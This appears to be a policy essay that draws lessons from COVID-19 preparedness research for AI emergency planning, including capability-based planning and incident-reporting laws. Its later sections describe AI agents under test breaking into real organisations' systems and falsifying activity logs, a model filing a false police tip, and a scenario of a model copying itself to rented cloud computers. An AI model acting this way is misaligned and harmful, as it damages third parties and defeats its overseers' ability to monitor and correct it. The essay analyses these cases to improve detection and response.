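*Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) avoided modelled death counts by using only the 59 countries with complete monthly death records from 2015 to 2024. It measured excess mortality as a percentage above each country's 2015–2019 trend. Across all 59, higher GHS scores were associated with lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021, but the association was weak from 2022.

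The researchers then divided the countries into advanced and emerging economies, using the International Monetary Fund's classification. Within each group the association shrank, and in most years it was no longer statistically significant. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that four rich countries and four poorer ones have these results:

| Country | Group | Preparedness score | Excess mortality |
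|---|---|---|---|
| A | Rich | 50 | 4% |
| B | Rich | 50 | 8% |
| C | Rich | 70 | 4% |
| D | Rich | 70 | 8% |
| E | Poorer | 30 | 14% |
| F | Poorer | 30 | 18% |
| G | Poorer | 50 | 14% |
| H | Poorer | 50 | 18% |

Across all eight countries, preparedness and excess mortality have a correlation of −0.66, and excess mortality falls by 2.5 percentage points for every ten points of preparedness. But within the rich and poorer groups, the correlation is exactly zero. The rich countries averaged 6% excess mortality whether they scored 50 or 70, and the poorer countries averaged 16% whether they scored 30 or 50. The pooled figure implies that a poorer country would cut excess mortality by five percentage points if it raised its score from 30 to 50, but the results for the poorer countries don't support that.

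Statisticians call this confounding. A third factor, here wealth, raises preparedness scores and separately lowers deaths, so the two are correlated even if neither affects the other. In the real data, advanced economies averaged 57.9 on the index and emerging ones 47.4, and the emerging economies had higher excess mortality in the first two years. Goldschmidt's European figures also fit this explanation, since income per person predicted excess mortality (−0.71) about as well as the GHS score did (−0.69).

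Jang and colleagues also included all six categories of the index and the type of economy in one model of excess mortality in 2021. Only early detection and risk environment had statistically significant associations with lower mortality. Risk environment contributed more. It describes how well a country is governed and how resilient its society is, so it is the category least like preparedness in the ordinary sense. The health-system score added little. However, the six scores are correlated, so the model cannot precisely separate their contributions.

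Splitting 59 countries into two groups leaves each group small, with a narrower range of scores, so the analysis could easily miss a real but modest benefit. Larger studies that adjusted for income in a single regression did find a benefit. In the 2023 study by Ledesma and colleagues, scoring five points higher on the index was associated with a mortality ratio 0.21 lower after adjustment for income. Boyd, Baker and Wilson adjusted for both income and corruption in *The Global Health Security Index*, a research summary published in December 2025. They calculated that a non-island country with 100 excess deaths per 100,000 people would have had about 27 fewer if it had scored ten points higher.

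The disagreement is real, and it is largely about how to adjust for income. Members of the *Lancet* team argued in 2024 that assessments of preparedness measures had to do this properly. This is difficult partly because the effect of wealth is not linear. Nenoff, Habershon and colleagues (2026), in *Mortality risk during the COVID-19 pandemic is shaped by human development*, condensed about 500 development indicators into ten and used them, with case counts and other data, to predict excess mortality in 174 countries. The model explained about half of the variation. Countries at a middle level of development fared worst. A regression that assumes each extra dollar or percent of income has the same effect everywhere could therefore attribute effects of development to preparedness.

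### Which way the cause runs

Besides confounding, another problem is that there are too few countries to trust any single regression when there are many possible explanations. *Explaining international differences in excess mortality due to Covid-19* (Brown, Dattilo and Rockey, 2025) considered dozens of possible explanations for excess mortality in 162 countries in 2020, before vaccines had much effect. It therefore used Bayesian model averaging, which fits many regressions with different combinations of explanations and gives more weight to those that fit well without being too complicated. The result is a probability, for each explanation, that it belongs in the model.

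In Brown and colleagues' fuller analysis, which compared countries while allowing for differences between continents, the GHS score had a probability of almost 1. Surprisingly, higher scores went with more deaths. Brown and colleagues doubted that preparedness caused the deaths and suggested reverse causation, in which the countries most at risk had been the ones that prepared. The result also covers only 2020, the year in which Goldschmidt's European correlation was positive and then vanished, so timing may be part of the explanation.

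School closures are a clearer case. They were also associated with higher excess mortality, but Brown and colleagues thought it likely that governments closed schools in response to high mortality. The same could be true of any emergency measure that governments adopt when things are going badly. An average over the year doesn't show whether a country closed schools early and avoided deaths or closed them late because people were already dying.

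### State capacity, democracy and federalism

The rule of law was one of the best predictors in Brown and colleagues' study. In their simpler analysis, a country one standard deviation stronger on this measure had 0.24 fewer excess deaths per 1,000 people, and the estimated difference was larger in their fuller analysis. The difference barely changed when they controlled for government policies such as restrictions on gatherings. They took this to mean that well-governed countries carried out similar policies better.

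da Silva, Novaes and colleagues (2023), in *National governance and excess mortality due to COVID-19 in 213 countries*, reached a similar result with *The Economist*'s mortality estimates. Despite the title, their main regressions covered 143 countries for 2020 and slightly fewer for later years. Corruption control, government effectiveness, regulatory quality and the rule of law were so closely related that the researchers combined them into one measure. Countries that scored higher on it had lower excess mortality in all three years studied, and better-governed countries also began vaccinating earlier. The final models adjusted for age and body weight but not for income, which usually goes with good government, so some of the apparent benefit may come from wealth.

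In the *Lancet* study by Bollyky and colleagues, however, neither government effectiveness nor state fragility was significantly associated with infections or fatality. The study adjusted for income, and it examined infections and fatality separately, whereas excess mortality also includes indirect deaths, for which government effectiveness could plausibly matter most. In the emerging economies that Jang and colleagues studied, deaths other than reported COVID-19 deaths were about 10% above normal in 2020 and 2021, while in advanced economies they stayed near normal. Some of that excess will have been undiagnosed COVID-19 deaths.

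Among the measures in the GHS Index, general government effectiveness was more strongly associated with lower excess mortality than formal emergency preparations were. Ledesma and colleagues found in 2023 that, before any adjustment for income, government effectiveness had a correlation of −0.60 with age-adjusted excess mortality, compared with −0.27 for emergency planning. The correlations for exercising those plans (−0.12) and for emergency response operations (−0.03) were not statistically significant. The exercise scores record whether there is public evidence that a country held an exercise, which is a poor guide to whether the exercise was good or whether anyone fixed the problems it revealed.

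Democracy seems to have made little difference on average. The *Lancet* study found no significant association between either outcome and electoral democracy or populist leadership. Voice and accountability, a World Bank measure of political participation and freedom of expression, had no significant association with excess mortality in any year in da Silva and colleagues' study, and was no better than chance as a predictor in Brown and colleagues' study. Governments that suppress bad news may publish unreliable death figures, so these results are only weak evidence that dictatorships did as well as democracies.

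None of these studies measured federalism, so they cannot show whether countries that divide power between national and regional governments did better or worse. The better evidence comes from reviews of how particular federations worked.

### Islands and countries with experience of SARS

Islands did much better than other places. Boyd and colleagues found that island jurisdictions averaged 59 excess deaths per 100,000 people in 2020 and 2021, compared with 193 elsewhere. Among the islands, they found no meaningful relationship between GHS preparedness scores and mortality, and they concluded that the ability to close a border had mattered more than anything the index measured. This supports the suspicion that geography helped New Zealand and Australia, though it did not help Britain, which Boyd and colleagues also counted as an island. A sea border gives a government the option of keeping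 the virus out. In a related study of 193 jurisdictions, *Impact of Covid-19 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes* (2025), the countries that used this option, by explicitly trying to exclude or eliminate the virus, tended to have low excess mortality.

Many people credit the early success of several Asian countries to their experience of SARS in 2003 or MERS, another coronavirus disease, in the following decade. This is plausible but hard to test with regressions. Few countries had serious outbreaks of either disease, and most that did are in East or Southeast Asia, so a regression could hardly separate the effect of that experience from the effects of other things the region has in common. The *Lancet* study's adjustment for past exposure to related viruses does not help, because it counted the bat species that carry them to account for possible immunity, not for what officials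 had learned.

Vietnam had a mediocre GHS score of 49.1, and early commentators attributed its very low case numbers to its experience with SARS and later epidemics. Daily cases stayed mostly in single digits until April 2021. Then the Delta variant arrived, and by September Vietnam was recording more than 13,000 cases a day despite one of the world's strictest lockdowns, according to Goldschmidt. Whatever officials had learned from SARS helped them against the first version of the virus for over a year, but it was not enough against a more transmissible one. Brown and colleagues found weak evidence that countries with more malaria deaths did better, which could reflect practice with infectious disease or some biological protection. Experience of natural disasters made no difference.

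### Scores for AI readiness

The consultancy Oxford Insights publishes a Government AI Readiness Index, which ranks governments on how well placed they are to use AI in public services and gives credit for measures such as a national AI strategy. It does not claim to measure readiness for an AI emergency, and ministers should not treat a high rank as evidence of it. An emergency score would probably be based on whether a country had a response plan, an evaluation agency and a law that allowed ministers to stop a dangerous model. The GHS Index scored countries on similar criteria for disease, where there were far more past emergencies to learn from, yet researchers still dispute whether it predicted anything that national wealth did not.

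This is a much stronger reason to distrust the score than to distrust the plan, agency or law. The regressions compare averages across more than a hundred countries, most of which have no frontier developer and would play little part in containing a dangerous model. They cannot show whether Britain's AI Security Institute would be useful in a crisis. The early-detection result modestly supports investing in ways to notice trouble. Failing to find an association also does not prove that a capacity was useless, especially when a government had it and did not use it.

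A better score would measure performance. Assessors could phone a government's AI emergency contact at night without warning and time how long it takes to reach someone with authority to act. They could also check whether an agency has fixed the faults found in its last exercise. Such tests cost more than reading strategy documents, and governments would have to agree to them. They would still not measure political leadership, which Bollyky and colleagues thought the pandemic scores had left out.

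## Plans, exercises and whether lessons were carried out

Countries got higher preparedness scores for having a pandemic plan. Britain and Australia both had one in January 2020, but both plans were mainly for influenza, and neither government had recently tested whether its plan would work for anything else.

### Plans for the wrong pandemic

An influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020 (Mengesha, Collins et al., 2026, *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*). Influenza was a reasonable guess, since it had caused earlier pandemics. But people without symptoms could spread COVID-19, and the planners had not prepared for that. They had also assumed that a pandemic disease would spread whatever the government did. The Independent reported that they planned to treat the sick and bury the dead, accepted some level of illness and death as "inevitable",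 and gave no thought to suppressing the disease (*Government's 'fatal strategic flaws' in Covid planning led to avoidable deaths*). Hallett, the chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, said that nobody had properly tested the 2011 pandemic strategy, and that the government abandoned it without applying or adapting it (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2024).

Australia's planners had considered school closures, border closures and supervised quarantine, but ruled them out because they did not expect the public to tolerate them. The government used all of them early in the pandemic. According to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, witnesses repeatedly told the Australian inquiry panel that closing the international border was the most important decision of the response. Because nobody had planned how to close the border, officials had no efficient way to decide who should be exempt, and many Australians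 were stranded abroad.

People who plan for AI emergencies could make either mistake. They could prepare for a dangerous model that stays in its developer's data centre, and then face one that is already running elsewhere. Or they could assume that no minister would order a cloud company to cut off paying customers, and so never find out how long a cutoff would take.

Still, Australia did well with a poor plan. A study from the Blavatnik School of Government at Oxford compared Britain, Italy, Germany, Australia and Singapore in the first half of 2020 and concluded that readiness depended less on a country's crisis plans than on the general condition of its government, including how well national and local officials already worked together. This fits the statistical evidence on government effectiveness. But Australia's panel thought the improvised measures worked less well than planned ones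 would have. Australia could also close its sea border while officials worked out the details, whereas officials in an AI emergency might have much less time to improvise.

The Australian panel wanted a general plan with separate modules for different kinds of disease, and exercises that vary the disease, the length of the crisis and whether a vaccine is available. The Blavatnik study recommended checking how easily people could adapt a plan to an unforeseen crisis. Britain had not done this with its influenza plan.

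### Exercises that found the problem

In 2016 the British government held Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal of a severe influenza pandemic. The final report concluded that the country's preparedness and response were "currently not sufficient" for a severe pandemic that affected every sector. The conclusion was correct, and the government had more than three years to act on it. According to Peters, in *Lloyd*, the Covid-19 Inquiry heard that officials kept the lessons secret from local government, which would have had to provide many services in a pandemic. The Inquiry found that the government had not learned from the exercise.

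Acting on the lessons from Cygnus would probably have helped, because extra capacity is useful in most health emergencies. But it would not have fixed everything, because officials who spend three days rehearsing for influenza have little reason to ask whether the country could test and trace millions of people for an unfamiliar virus.

In 2017 a team led by WHO rated the Australian health system's emergency preparedness as high, although Australia had last held a full test involving several levels of government in 2008. In 2018 the national government tested how other departments would support the health department in a crisis. The test showed that existing arrangements could handle an ordinary crisis but that a "very significant or near-existential" one would overwhelm them. Nobody told the responsible minister this until after the pandemic had started.

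Both exercises exposed real weaknesses, but the findings did not reach some of the people who needed them. Hallett proposed that each government publish its findings within three months of an exercise and an action plan within six, and put both in one online archive open to everyone involved in emergency planning, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*.

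Officials will find it harder to follow this advice for AI. A report on how the government failed to contain a rogue model could help an attacker, so officials will have a good reason to classify it. But developers and cloud companies would carry out much of the response, so they would need at least the findings about their own part in it.

### What governments did with the recommendations

The best count of follow-through comes from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which tracks what agencies do about each of its recommendations. GAO had made 428 recommendations on COVID-19 by April 2024, according to its report *COVID-19 Lessons Can Help Agencies Better Prepare for Future Emergencies* (2024). Agencies had fully addressed 198, and 220 were still open, 35 of them partly addressed. GAO had closed the other ten as no longer valid or not implemented. Congress had fully addressed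 two of the 24 matters GAO had referred to it.

These figures are only a rough guide, because they count a minor change in procedure the same as a national testing strategy. Some agencies had also had little time to respond, since the auditors had made about 150 of the recommendations since March 2022. But delay can make a recommendation worthless. In September 2020 GAO recommended collecting fuller data on cases and deaths in nursing homes, back to the start of that year. Three years later nobody had done it, and the auditors gave up because reconstructing the records would by then have taken resources from residents' care.

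In Britain, Hallett gave the four governments six months to respond to the ten recommendations in her first report. The UK government has acted on several of them, though not always as she asked. She asked for a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years. Exercise PEGASUS, the largest in the country's history, brought together national departments, the devolved governments and local emergency planners over three main days. Officials used its initial findings in a pandemic strategy published in March 2026. But the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) sets a target of winter 2026 for the full report, long after Hallett's three-month deadline.

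Hallett also recommended a single independent statutory body to oversee preparedness for emergencies that affect the whole country. According to a minister's written answer to Parliament, *UK Resilience Academy* (Jarvis, 2026), the government chose to convene panels of outside experts to examine its plans. The Cabinet Office ran a pilot in December 2025. Such panels may well find faults, but they are less secure than a statutory body because a later government could stop convening them without asking Parliament.

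The government has responded more directly to the influenza problem by widening its worst-case pandemic scenario to cover all five routes by which diseases spread. Officials are reviewing whether to assess several scenarios for each risk, and will start applying the findings in 2027, three years after Hallett's report.

Australia's panel wanted the most urgent changes made within 12 to 18 months. One was to finish setting up the Australian Centre for Disease Control. *Covid-19 Inquiry*, a March 2026 briefing by Baker, Kvalsvig and colleagues, describes forming the centre as one of Australia's first actions after the inquiry. The panel also wanted the centre to build a national data system, improve wastewater surveillance and review the country's preparedness every two years. Those tasks matter more than founding the agency and will take longer. When the briefing was published, New Zealand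 had just received the last of its royal commission's 63 recommendations, and Baker and colleagues urged its government to respond quickly.

### Slow inquiries and quick reviews

Hallett's inquiry began considering evidence on preparedness in July 2022, heard 68 witnesses in June and July 2023 and reported a year later, according to NHS Providers (2024). That was more than four years after the first lockdown, and hearings on other subjects continued until March 2026. If an inquiry into an AI emergency took as long, its advice would be about models that developers had already replaced several times.

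Reviewers can publish findings before a crisis ends. GAO's auditors reported throughout the pandemic and eventually produced 11 comprehensive reports and more than 200 narrower ones. Sweden's commission published its findings on the care of older people in December 2020. Early reviewers see fewer documents and cannot know how the crisis will end, so they are poorly placed to judge a whole strategy. They can still check narrower questions, such as whether a laboratory ran out of capacity.

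Britain would have benefited from such a review in the summer of 2020, before ministers repeated their mistakes from the spring. A team with three months could have told ministers how much their delay in March had mattered and what to fix before the second wave, though it could not have settled whether lockdowns did more good than harm.

New Zealand's second group of commissioners wanted to make such reviews compulsory. They recommended creating a legal duty to review strategy regularly and report to Parliament during a severe pandemic, setting up an independent review board, or doing both. They thought more structured reviews could have led the government to reconsider its strategy sooner during Auckland's long lockdown in late 2021.

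After an AI emergency, a government could appoint a small technical team to report within weeks and leave blame to a later inquiry with legal powers. The team would need immediate access to the developer's records, because a company may not keep detailed computer logs for years.

### Planning for capabilities

Governments usually plan for emergencies by estimating how likely each danger is and how much harm it would do, then preparing for the worst combinations. British officials assess the likelihood of each risk over the next two to five years. Mengesha and colleagues point out that these officials exclude anything less likely than once in 100,000 years. This approach works tolerably well for floods, which have a long record. But experts disagree so widely about AI that officials who rely on likelihood estimates could exclude the emergency that ends up happening.

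Capability-based planning, which American defence and homeland security officials already use, does not require a forecast. Planners imagine many different crises and ask what a government would need to be able to do in each. Mengesha and colleagues adapted the method to AI in three steps.

The first step is to choose scenarios without favouring the most familiar ones. The team picked four classes of danger: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. For each class, it defined three ways in which scenarios can differ, with two possible values for each. For loss of control, these were whether access to the AI is concentrated or widespread, whether the harm is tangible, and whether AI has begun to improve itself. This gave eight combinations per class, and the team looked for a scenario to fit each one. It wanted to avoid what happened in the United States,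 where 12 of the 15 official planning scenarios concerned terrorism, which skewed the list of capabilities that officials drew from them.

Next, raters judge each capability in each scenario. A capability combines an action with a target, such as containing a model that is already in use or cutting off computing power. The raters answer five questions:

| Criterion | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
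| Applicable (A) | Does the scenario create a need for this capability? | Yes or no |
| Deployable (D) | Could a competent government use it in time without special preparation? | Yes or no |
| Necessary (N) | Would the response fail without it? | Yes or no |
| Effectiveness (E) | How much would it improve the outcome? | 1 to 3 |
| Externalities (X) | How much harm would the action itself cause? | 1 to 3 |

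Finally, a government applies a decision rule that reflects its priorities. Two of the rules are:

no-regret: A = yes, E ≥ 2 and X ≤ 2

decisive-only: E = 3 and X ≤ 2

A capability's score is the share of scenarios in which it meets the rule. Suppose naming a lead agency would help moderately in all eight scenarios of a class, with little harm (E = 2, X = 1). Cutting off computing power would be decisive in two of them, with moderate harm (E = 3, X = 2), and irrelevant in the other six. Under the no-regret rule, the lead agency scores 100% and the cut-off 25%. Under the decisive-only rule, the lead agency scores 0% and the cut-off still scores 25%. A government that used only the no-regret rule might neglect the one action that could end two of the crises.

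The researchers' own ratings followed this pattern. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most rules. But under the decisive-only rule, mobilising institutions scored only 4%, and containing models already in use ranked first with 32%.

These rankings are only illustrations. The team rated 13 of its 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and did so itself because it lacked a panel of experts. It also preferred more severe scenarios when several fitted the same combination, which may have made special preparation look more necessary. The method identifies what a government should be able to do, but not what should trigger that action.

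In one preliminary result, some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 rated capabilities at once, with no realistic substitute for any of them. If that is right, a government that built half of them might get much less than half the protection. This is a reason to rehearse the whole response, since testing each agency separately would not reveal which part was missing.

### AI emergency plans in Britain, the United States and China

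The British government separates acute risks, which could cause a sudden emergency, from chronic ones, which do gradual damage. Jarvis (2026) told Parliament in another written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, that the 2025 National Risk Register, the public list of acute risks, refers to AI as a chronic risk. A separate register kept by the science and technology department does include loss of control. The main register's July 2026 update added seven risks, including cyberattacks on water, data and police systems (Defence Online, 2026), but the Cabinet Office still discussed AI itself under longer-term challenges.

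The label matters because officials write a worst-case scenario for each acute risk and make one department responsible for it. The government also has an internal National Capabilities Assessment. In 2026 it tested 23 kinds of response capability and, for the first time, had a dedicated team to challenge the results. Mengesha and colleagues consider this the only active route by which Britain could prepare for a sudden AI crisis. But no organisation is responsible for working out which AI capabilities the government needs across departments.

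By October the government was treating the problem as more urgent. It announced in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute were studying how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, which carry out complex tasks with little supervision. It acknowledged that such an incident could move faster and spread wider than the incidents that governments are designed to handle.

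In an early assessment in 2024, Wasil and colleagues examined US preparedness for AI emergencies using three scenarios: loss of control, theft of a model's weights, and biological weapons made with help from a public model. They noted that the National Preparedness Report did not include AI risks, and recommended formal plans for specific scenarios, regular drills and a dedicated emergency unit. They also proposed that in the first 48 hours after signs that AI research was accelerating dangerously, the government should halt development, secure the model's weights and bring together AI and national security experts. These steps assume that the model has not yet escaped.

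In October 2025 RAND argued that governments should plan how to respond to a loss of control over AI, and published an outline to help them start. Mengesha and colleagues think that both RAND and Wasil's team examined particular dangers in depth without covering the full range. This criticism is fair if a government treats either as its whole plan. AI planners could focus too narrowly on loss of control, as pandemic planners did on influenza. But a detailed plan for one danger is more useful during an emergency than a matrix of capabilities, and a government could use the matrix to decide which detailed plans to write.

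China has gone further in its written plans. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that the country's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as matters for monitoring and prevention. In September 2025 a national standards committee issued guidelines for companies that offer generative AI services. The guidelines set four levels of severity and four phases of response: prevention and preparedness, monitoring and warning, response and rescue, and recovery.

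Listing AI alongside earthquakes gives officials a reason to prepare but no instructions for containing a model. Zhang and colleagues found that Chinese rules mainly addressed harmful content and ordinary security problems, and that measures to prevent catastrophes remained underdeveloped. They recommended that regulators require developers to decide in advance what they would do if a model developed a dangerous capability.

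### A model copies itself to rented computers

Mengesha and colleagues suggest a scenario that any government could use to test its plans. In the scenario, an unreleased AI model copies itself onto computers rented from a cloud company. Suppose this happened in Britain in late 2026.

The developer might notice the escape, or the cloud company might see unusual activity on a customer's account. Officials would depend on one of the two to alert them. In October the government was still examining how companies should identify and report near misses.

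It is unclear who would take charge after the call. Britain normally gives each emergency to the department that handles the subject day to day, but four bodies issued the October announcement (the Cabinet Office, the AI Security Institute, the National Cyber Security Centre and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport), and any of them could claim a role. A UK parliamentary committee had already found a "distinct lack of clarity" about which departments were responsible for which parts of national security. Mengesha and colleagues recommend choosing a lead in advance for each class of crisis, which would require very few resources.

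Whoever took charge would want the cloud company to shut down the rented computers and preserve a record of what the model had done. If the company refused, ministers would need a legal power to compel it. The government was still considering whether to cover loss of control in its cyber security bill. If the computers were abroad, officials would need another government's help.

The largest recent rehearsals concern emergencies other than AI. PEGASUS simulated a pandemic, and in 2027 ministers and hundreds of officials will take part in Operation ALBISTON SHADOW, a multi-day exercise on hybrid attacks, which combine military and other means. It could test how quickly departments share information and make decisions, which would also matter in an AI emergency. To learn whether they could contain an escaped model, officials would have to run an exercise with an AI developer and a cloud company,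 start it without warning, and measure how long it took to find and shut down every copy.

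## Early detection: disease surveillance and AI incident reporting

British officials would learn of an escaped AI model only if a company noticed and told them. Health officials were in a similar position in January 2020, when they knew of infections only through what doctors and laboratories reported about the few patients who had been to hospital. Surveillance, the routine collection of data on where a threat is and how fast it is growing, is supposed to give officials a fuller picture.

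### From an infection to a minister's desk

News of an infection passes through five steps before a minister can act on it. Someone notices a possible case (detection) and tells the health authorities (reporting). A laboratory establishes that the patient has the disease (confirmation). Statisticians combine the result with others to estimate how large the outbreak is (collation), and someone gives that estimate to the people who decide what to do (delivery).

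In early 2020, most British infections went undetected. People without symptoms had no reason to see a doctor. Most of those who did get a test had it in hospital, about ten days after infection, and by then the epidemic was about ten times larger. Laboratories could process few tests, which limited how many cases could be confirmed. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*, limited testing and inadequate surveillance left decision-makers unaware of how far the virus was spreading undetected. The Department of Health and Social Care also gave the rest of government "misleading assurances". It was not clear until 13 March that the true number of cases was several times higher than earlier estimates, and the lockdown came ten days later.

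Even if officials had been more candid, a minister who read every official case count in February would still have underestimated the epidemic, because the counts missed most infections.

International data also suggest that finding and confirming cases mattered more than having a formal system for reporting them. Ledesma and colleagues (2024) compared each country's reported cases with IHME's estimate of its total infections. After adjusting for income, they found that countries with moderately high laboratory capacity recorded about twice as large a share of their infections as countries in the lowest category. A country's score for real-time surveillance and reporting was not associated with the share it recorded. The comparison is rough because the infection totals are modelled. But the result makes sense, since a reporting system can only pass on cases that someone has found.

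### Reported cases and random samples

In the first 100 days after each country's first case, reported cases worldwide were 2.67% of estimated infections. By the end of 2021, the cumulative figure was 5.32%.

Ledesma and colleagues found that the share of infections reported as cases rose and fell during the pandemic, so officials could not rely on case counts to follow the epidemic's growth. If the share had been constant, even at a low level, reported cases would have doubled whenever infections doubled. The share also differed between regions. It was 28.2% in high-income countries and 0.45% in sub-Saharan Africa, so at equal infection rates, the high-income countries would have reported about sixty times as many cases per person.

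An invented city of one million people shows how the count can mislead officials even about the direction of an epidemic:

| Week | Infected people | Share of them who get a test | Reported cases | Positive results in a random sample of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 5% | 500 | 100 |
| 2 | 20,000 | 3% | 600 | 200 |
| 3 | 15,000 | 10% | 1,500 | 150 |

In the second week infections double, but the laboratories are at capacity, so reported cases rise by only 20%. In the third week infections fall by a quarter, but new test centres open and reported cases more than double. A mayor who relied on reported cases would relax while infections were doubling and order restrictions after they had started to fall.

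The last column does not have this problem, because officials choose people at random and test them whether or not they feel ill:

estimated infections = (positive results ÷ sample size) × population

The sample gives 1% of the population in the first week, 2% in the second and 1.5% in the third, with a margin of error of 0.2 or 0.3 percentage points. (The table shows the average result; a real sample would vary a little by chance.)

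Britain's Office for National Statistics began a survey of this kind with the University of Oxford in late April 2020. It invited randomly chosen households to take regular swab tests, so the estimates it gave ministers did not depend on who sought a test, how many tests the clinics had, or changes in testing policy. Statisticians had to adjust for possible differences between people who agreed to take part and those who refused.

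The survey started a month after the first lockdown. An earlier start would have helped in March, but probably not in January. If only 100 people in the invented city were infected, a random sample of 10,000 would include one of them on average, and more than a third of such samples would include none. When a disease is still rare, officials do better to test the people most likely to have it, such as hospital patients with unexplained pneumonia.

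### Incident-reporting laws in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, both in force, require AI developers to report some incidents. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, will too from 1 January 2027.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
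| What counts | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights | Death or injury from loss of control or from theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights; catastrophic harm; some dangerous deception of the developer | Much the same as in California |
| Deadline | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code of practice | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public | 72 hours |
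| Recipient | The European Commission's AI Office | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The European Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models only since 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Reed Smith. The AI Act has a separate reporting duty for "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use in recruitment. But European lawmakers postponed the main requirements for those systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and vehicles, according to the law firm Cobalt. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes that the Commission issued a reporting template for the most capable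 general-purpose models in November 2025 but had not yet published its final guidance on high-risk systems.

California's deadlines, which Brookings summarises, are clearer than Europe's, but its definition of catastrophic harm is narrow. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* gives the threshold as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. If a model escapes its developer's control and nobody is hurt, the developer generally does not have to report it. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. Large developers must also send the state regular assessments of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, according to the law firm O'Melveny, so the state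 does not rely on incident reports alone.

### Two incidents in July 2026

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Five days after that intrusion ended, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The dates come from OpenAI's technical report on the first incident and ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026):

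| | Hugging Face | Philadelphia police |
|---|---|---|
| Event | 11–13 July | 18 July |
| Developer noticed | 19 July | 28 September |
| Developer told the organisation affected | 20 July | 7 October |
| Developer told the public | 21 July | 9 October |
| Days from first harm to notification | 9 | 81 |

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion without having to wait for OpenAI. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company said it had detected and responded to an intrusion earlier that week. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it had reported the matter to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. In Philadelphia, by contrast, the false tip went to spam and never reached homicide investigators. The police knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them, and they called the delay "unacceptable".

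Neither incident clearly triggered a duty to report. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services testified that the Hugging Face intrusion "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. The official could not have taken into account a report that the research group METR published later that month, which said the AI agents had falsified parts of their activity logs. Such falsification resembles the deception that California's law covers. It would still be hard to show that the law applied, because the agents were taking a hacking test and the state would have to prove a material increase in catastrophic risk.

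European lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubted that the company had to file the report it sent to Brussels. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, pointed out that Europe's rules may not cover the model that carried out most of the intrusion, an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argued that the intrusion was reportable but that future ones may not be. The doubt about internal models matters because a developer's newest and most capable model is usually unreleased.

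OpenAI has not handled every incident the same way. The Commission confirmed that the company had filed no formal report on another incident, known as RubyGems, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with OpenAI (Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission was still questioning both OpenAI and Anthropic in late November.

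The false tip caused no physical injury or large loss, so it almost certainly fell outside all three laws. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described it as one of several cases with minimal real-world impact. Anthropic notified the affected agencies and briefed the White House.

A stricter deadline would barely have helped the Philadelphia police. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the tip and nine more to tell them. Deadlines in these laws generally start when the developer discovers an incident, so even New York's 72-hour limit would have meant telling the police by 1 October instead of 7 October. Most of the delay came before anyone had a case to report, as it did for British ministers in February 2020.

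### Searching records and sampling them

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records for similar incidents, PBS reported. It reviewed about 141,000 test runs and found three cases, the earliest from April, in which its models had broken into the systems of real organisations. None of the organisations had noticed the break-ins before Anthropic told them, according to Fortune (2026).

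Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that its first search had missed some records of tests in which Claude had internet access. The company came across these records in August while preparing material for METR, and they contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. An automated first stage selected 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

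Epidemiologists would call this active case-finding, which means looking for cases where they are likely to be instead of waiting for reports. It found four incidents that had not been disclosed under any law. But a search only finds what its designers thought to look for, and nobody outside the company can tell from the result how much it missed.

At present, an AI company that searches hard for incidents will seem to have more of them than one that does not, just as countries that tested widely seemed to have more COVID-19. To help with this, a developer could randomly sample records of its models' work each month, including records that had set off no alarm, and have reviewers count specified kinds of misbehaviour, such as working around an access restriction. If an evaluation agency set the method, it could compare the rates over time and between companies.

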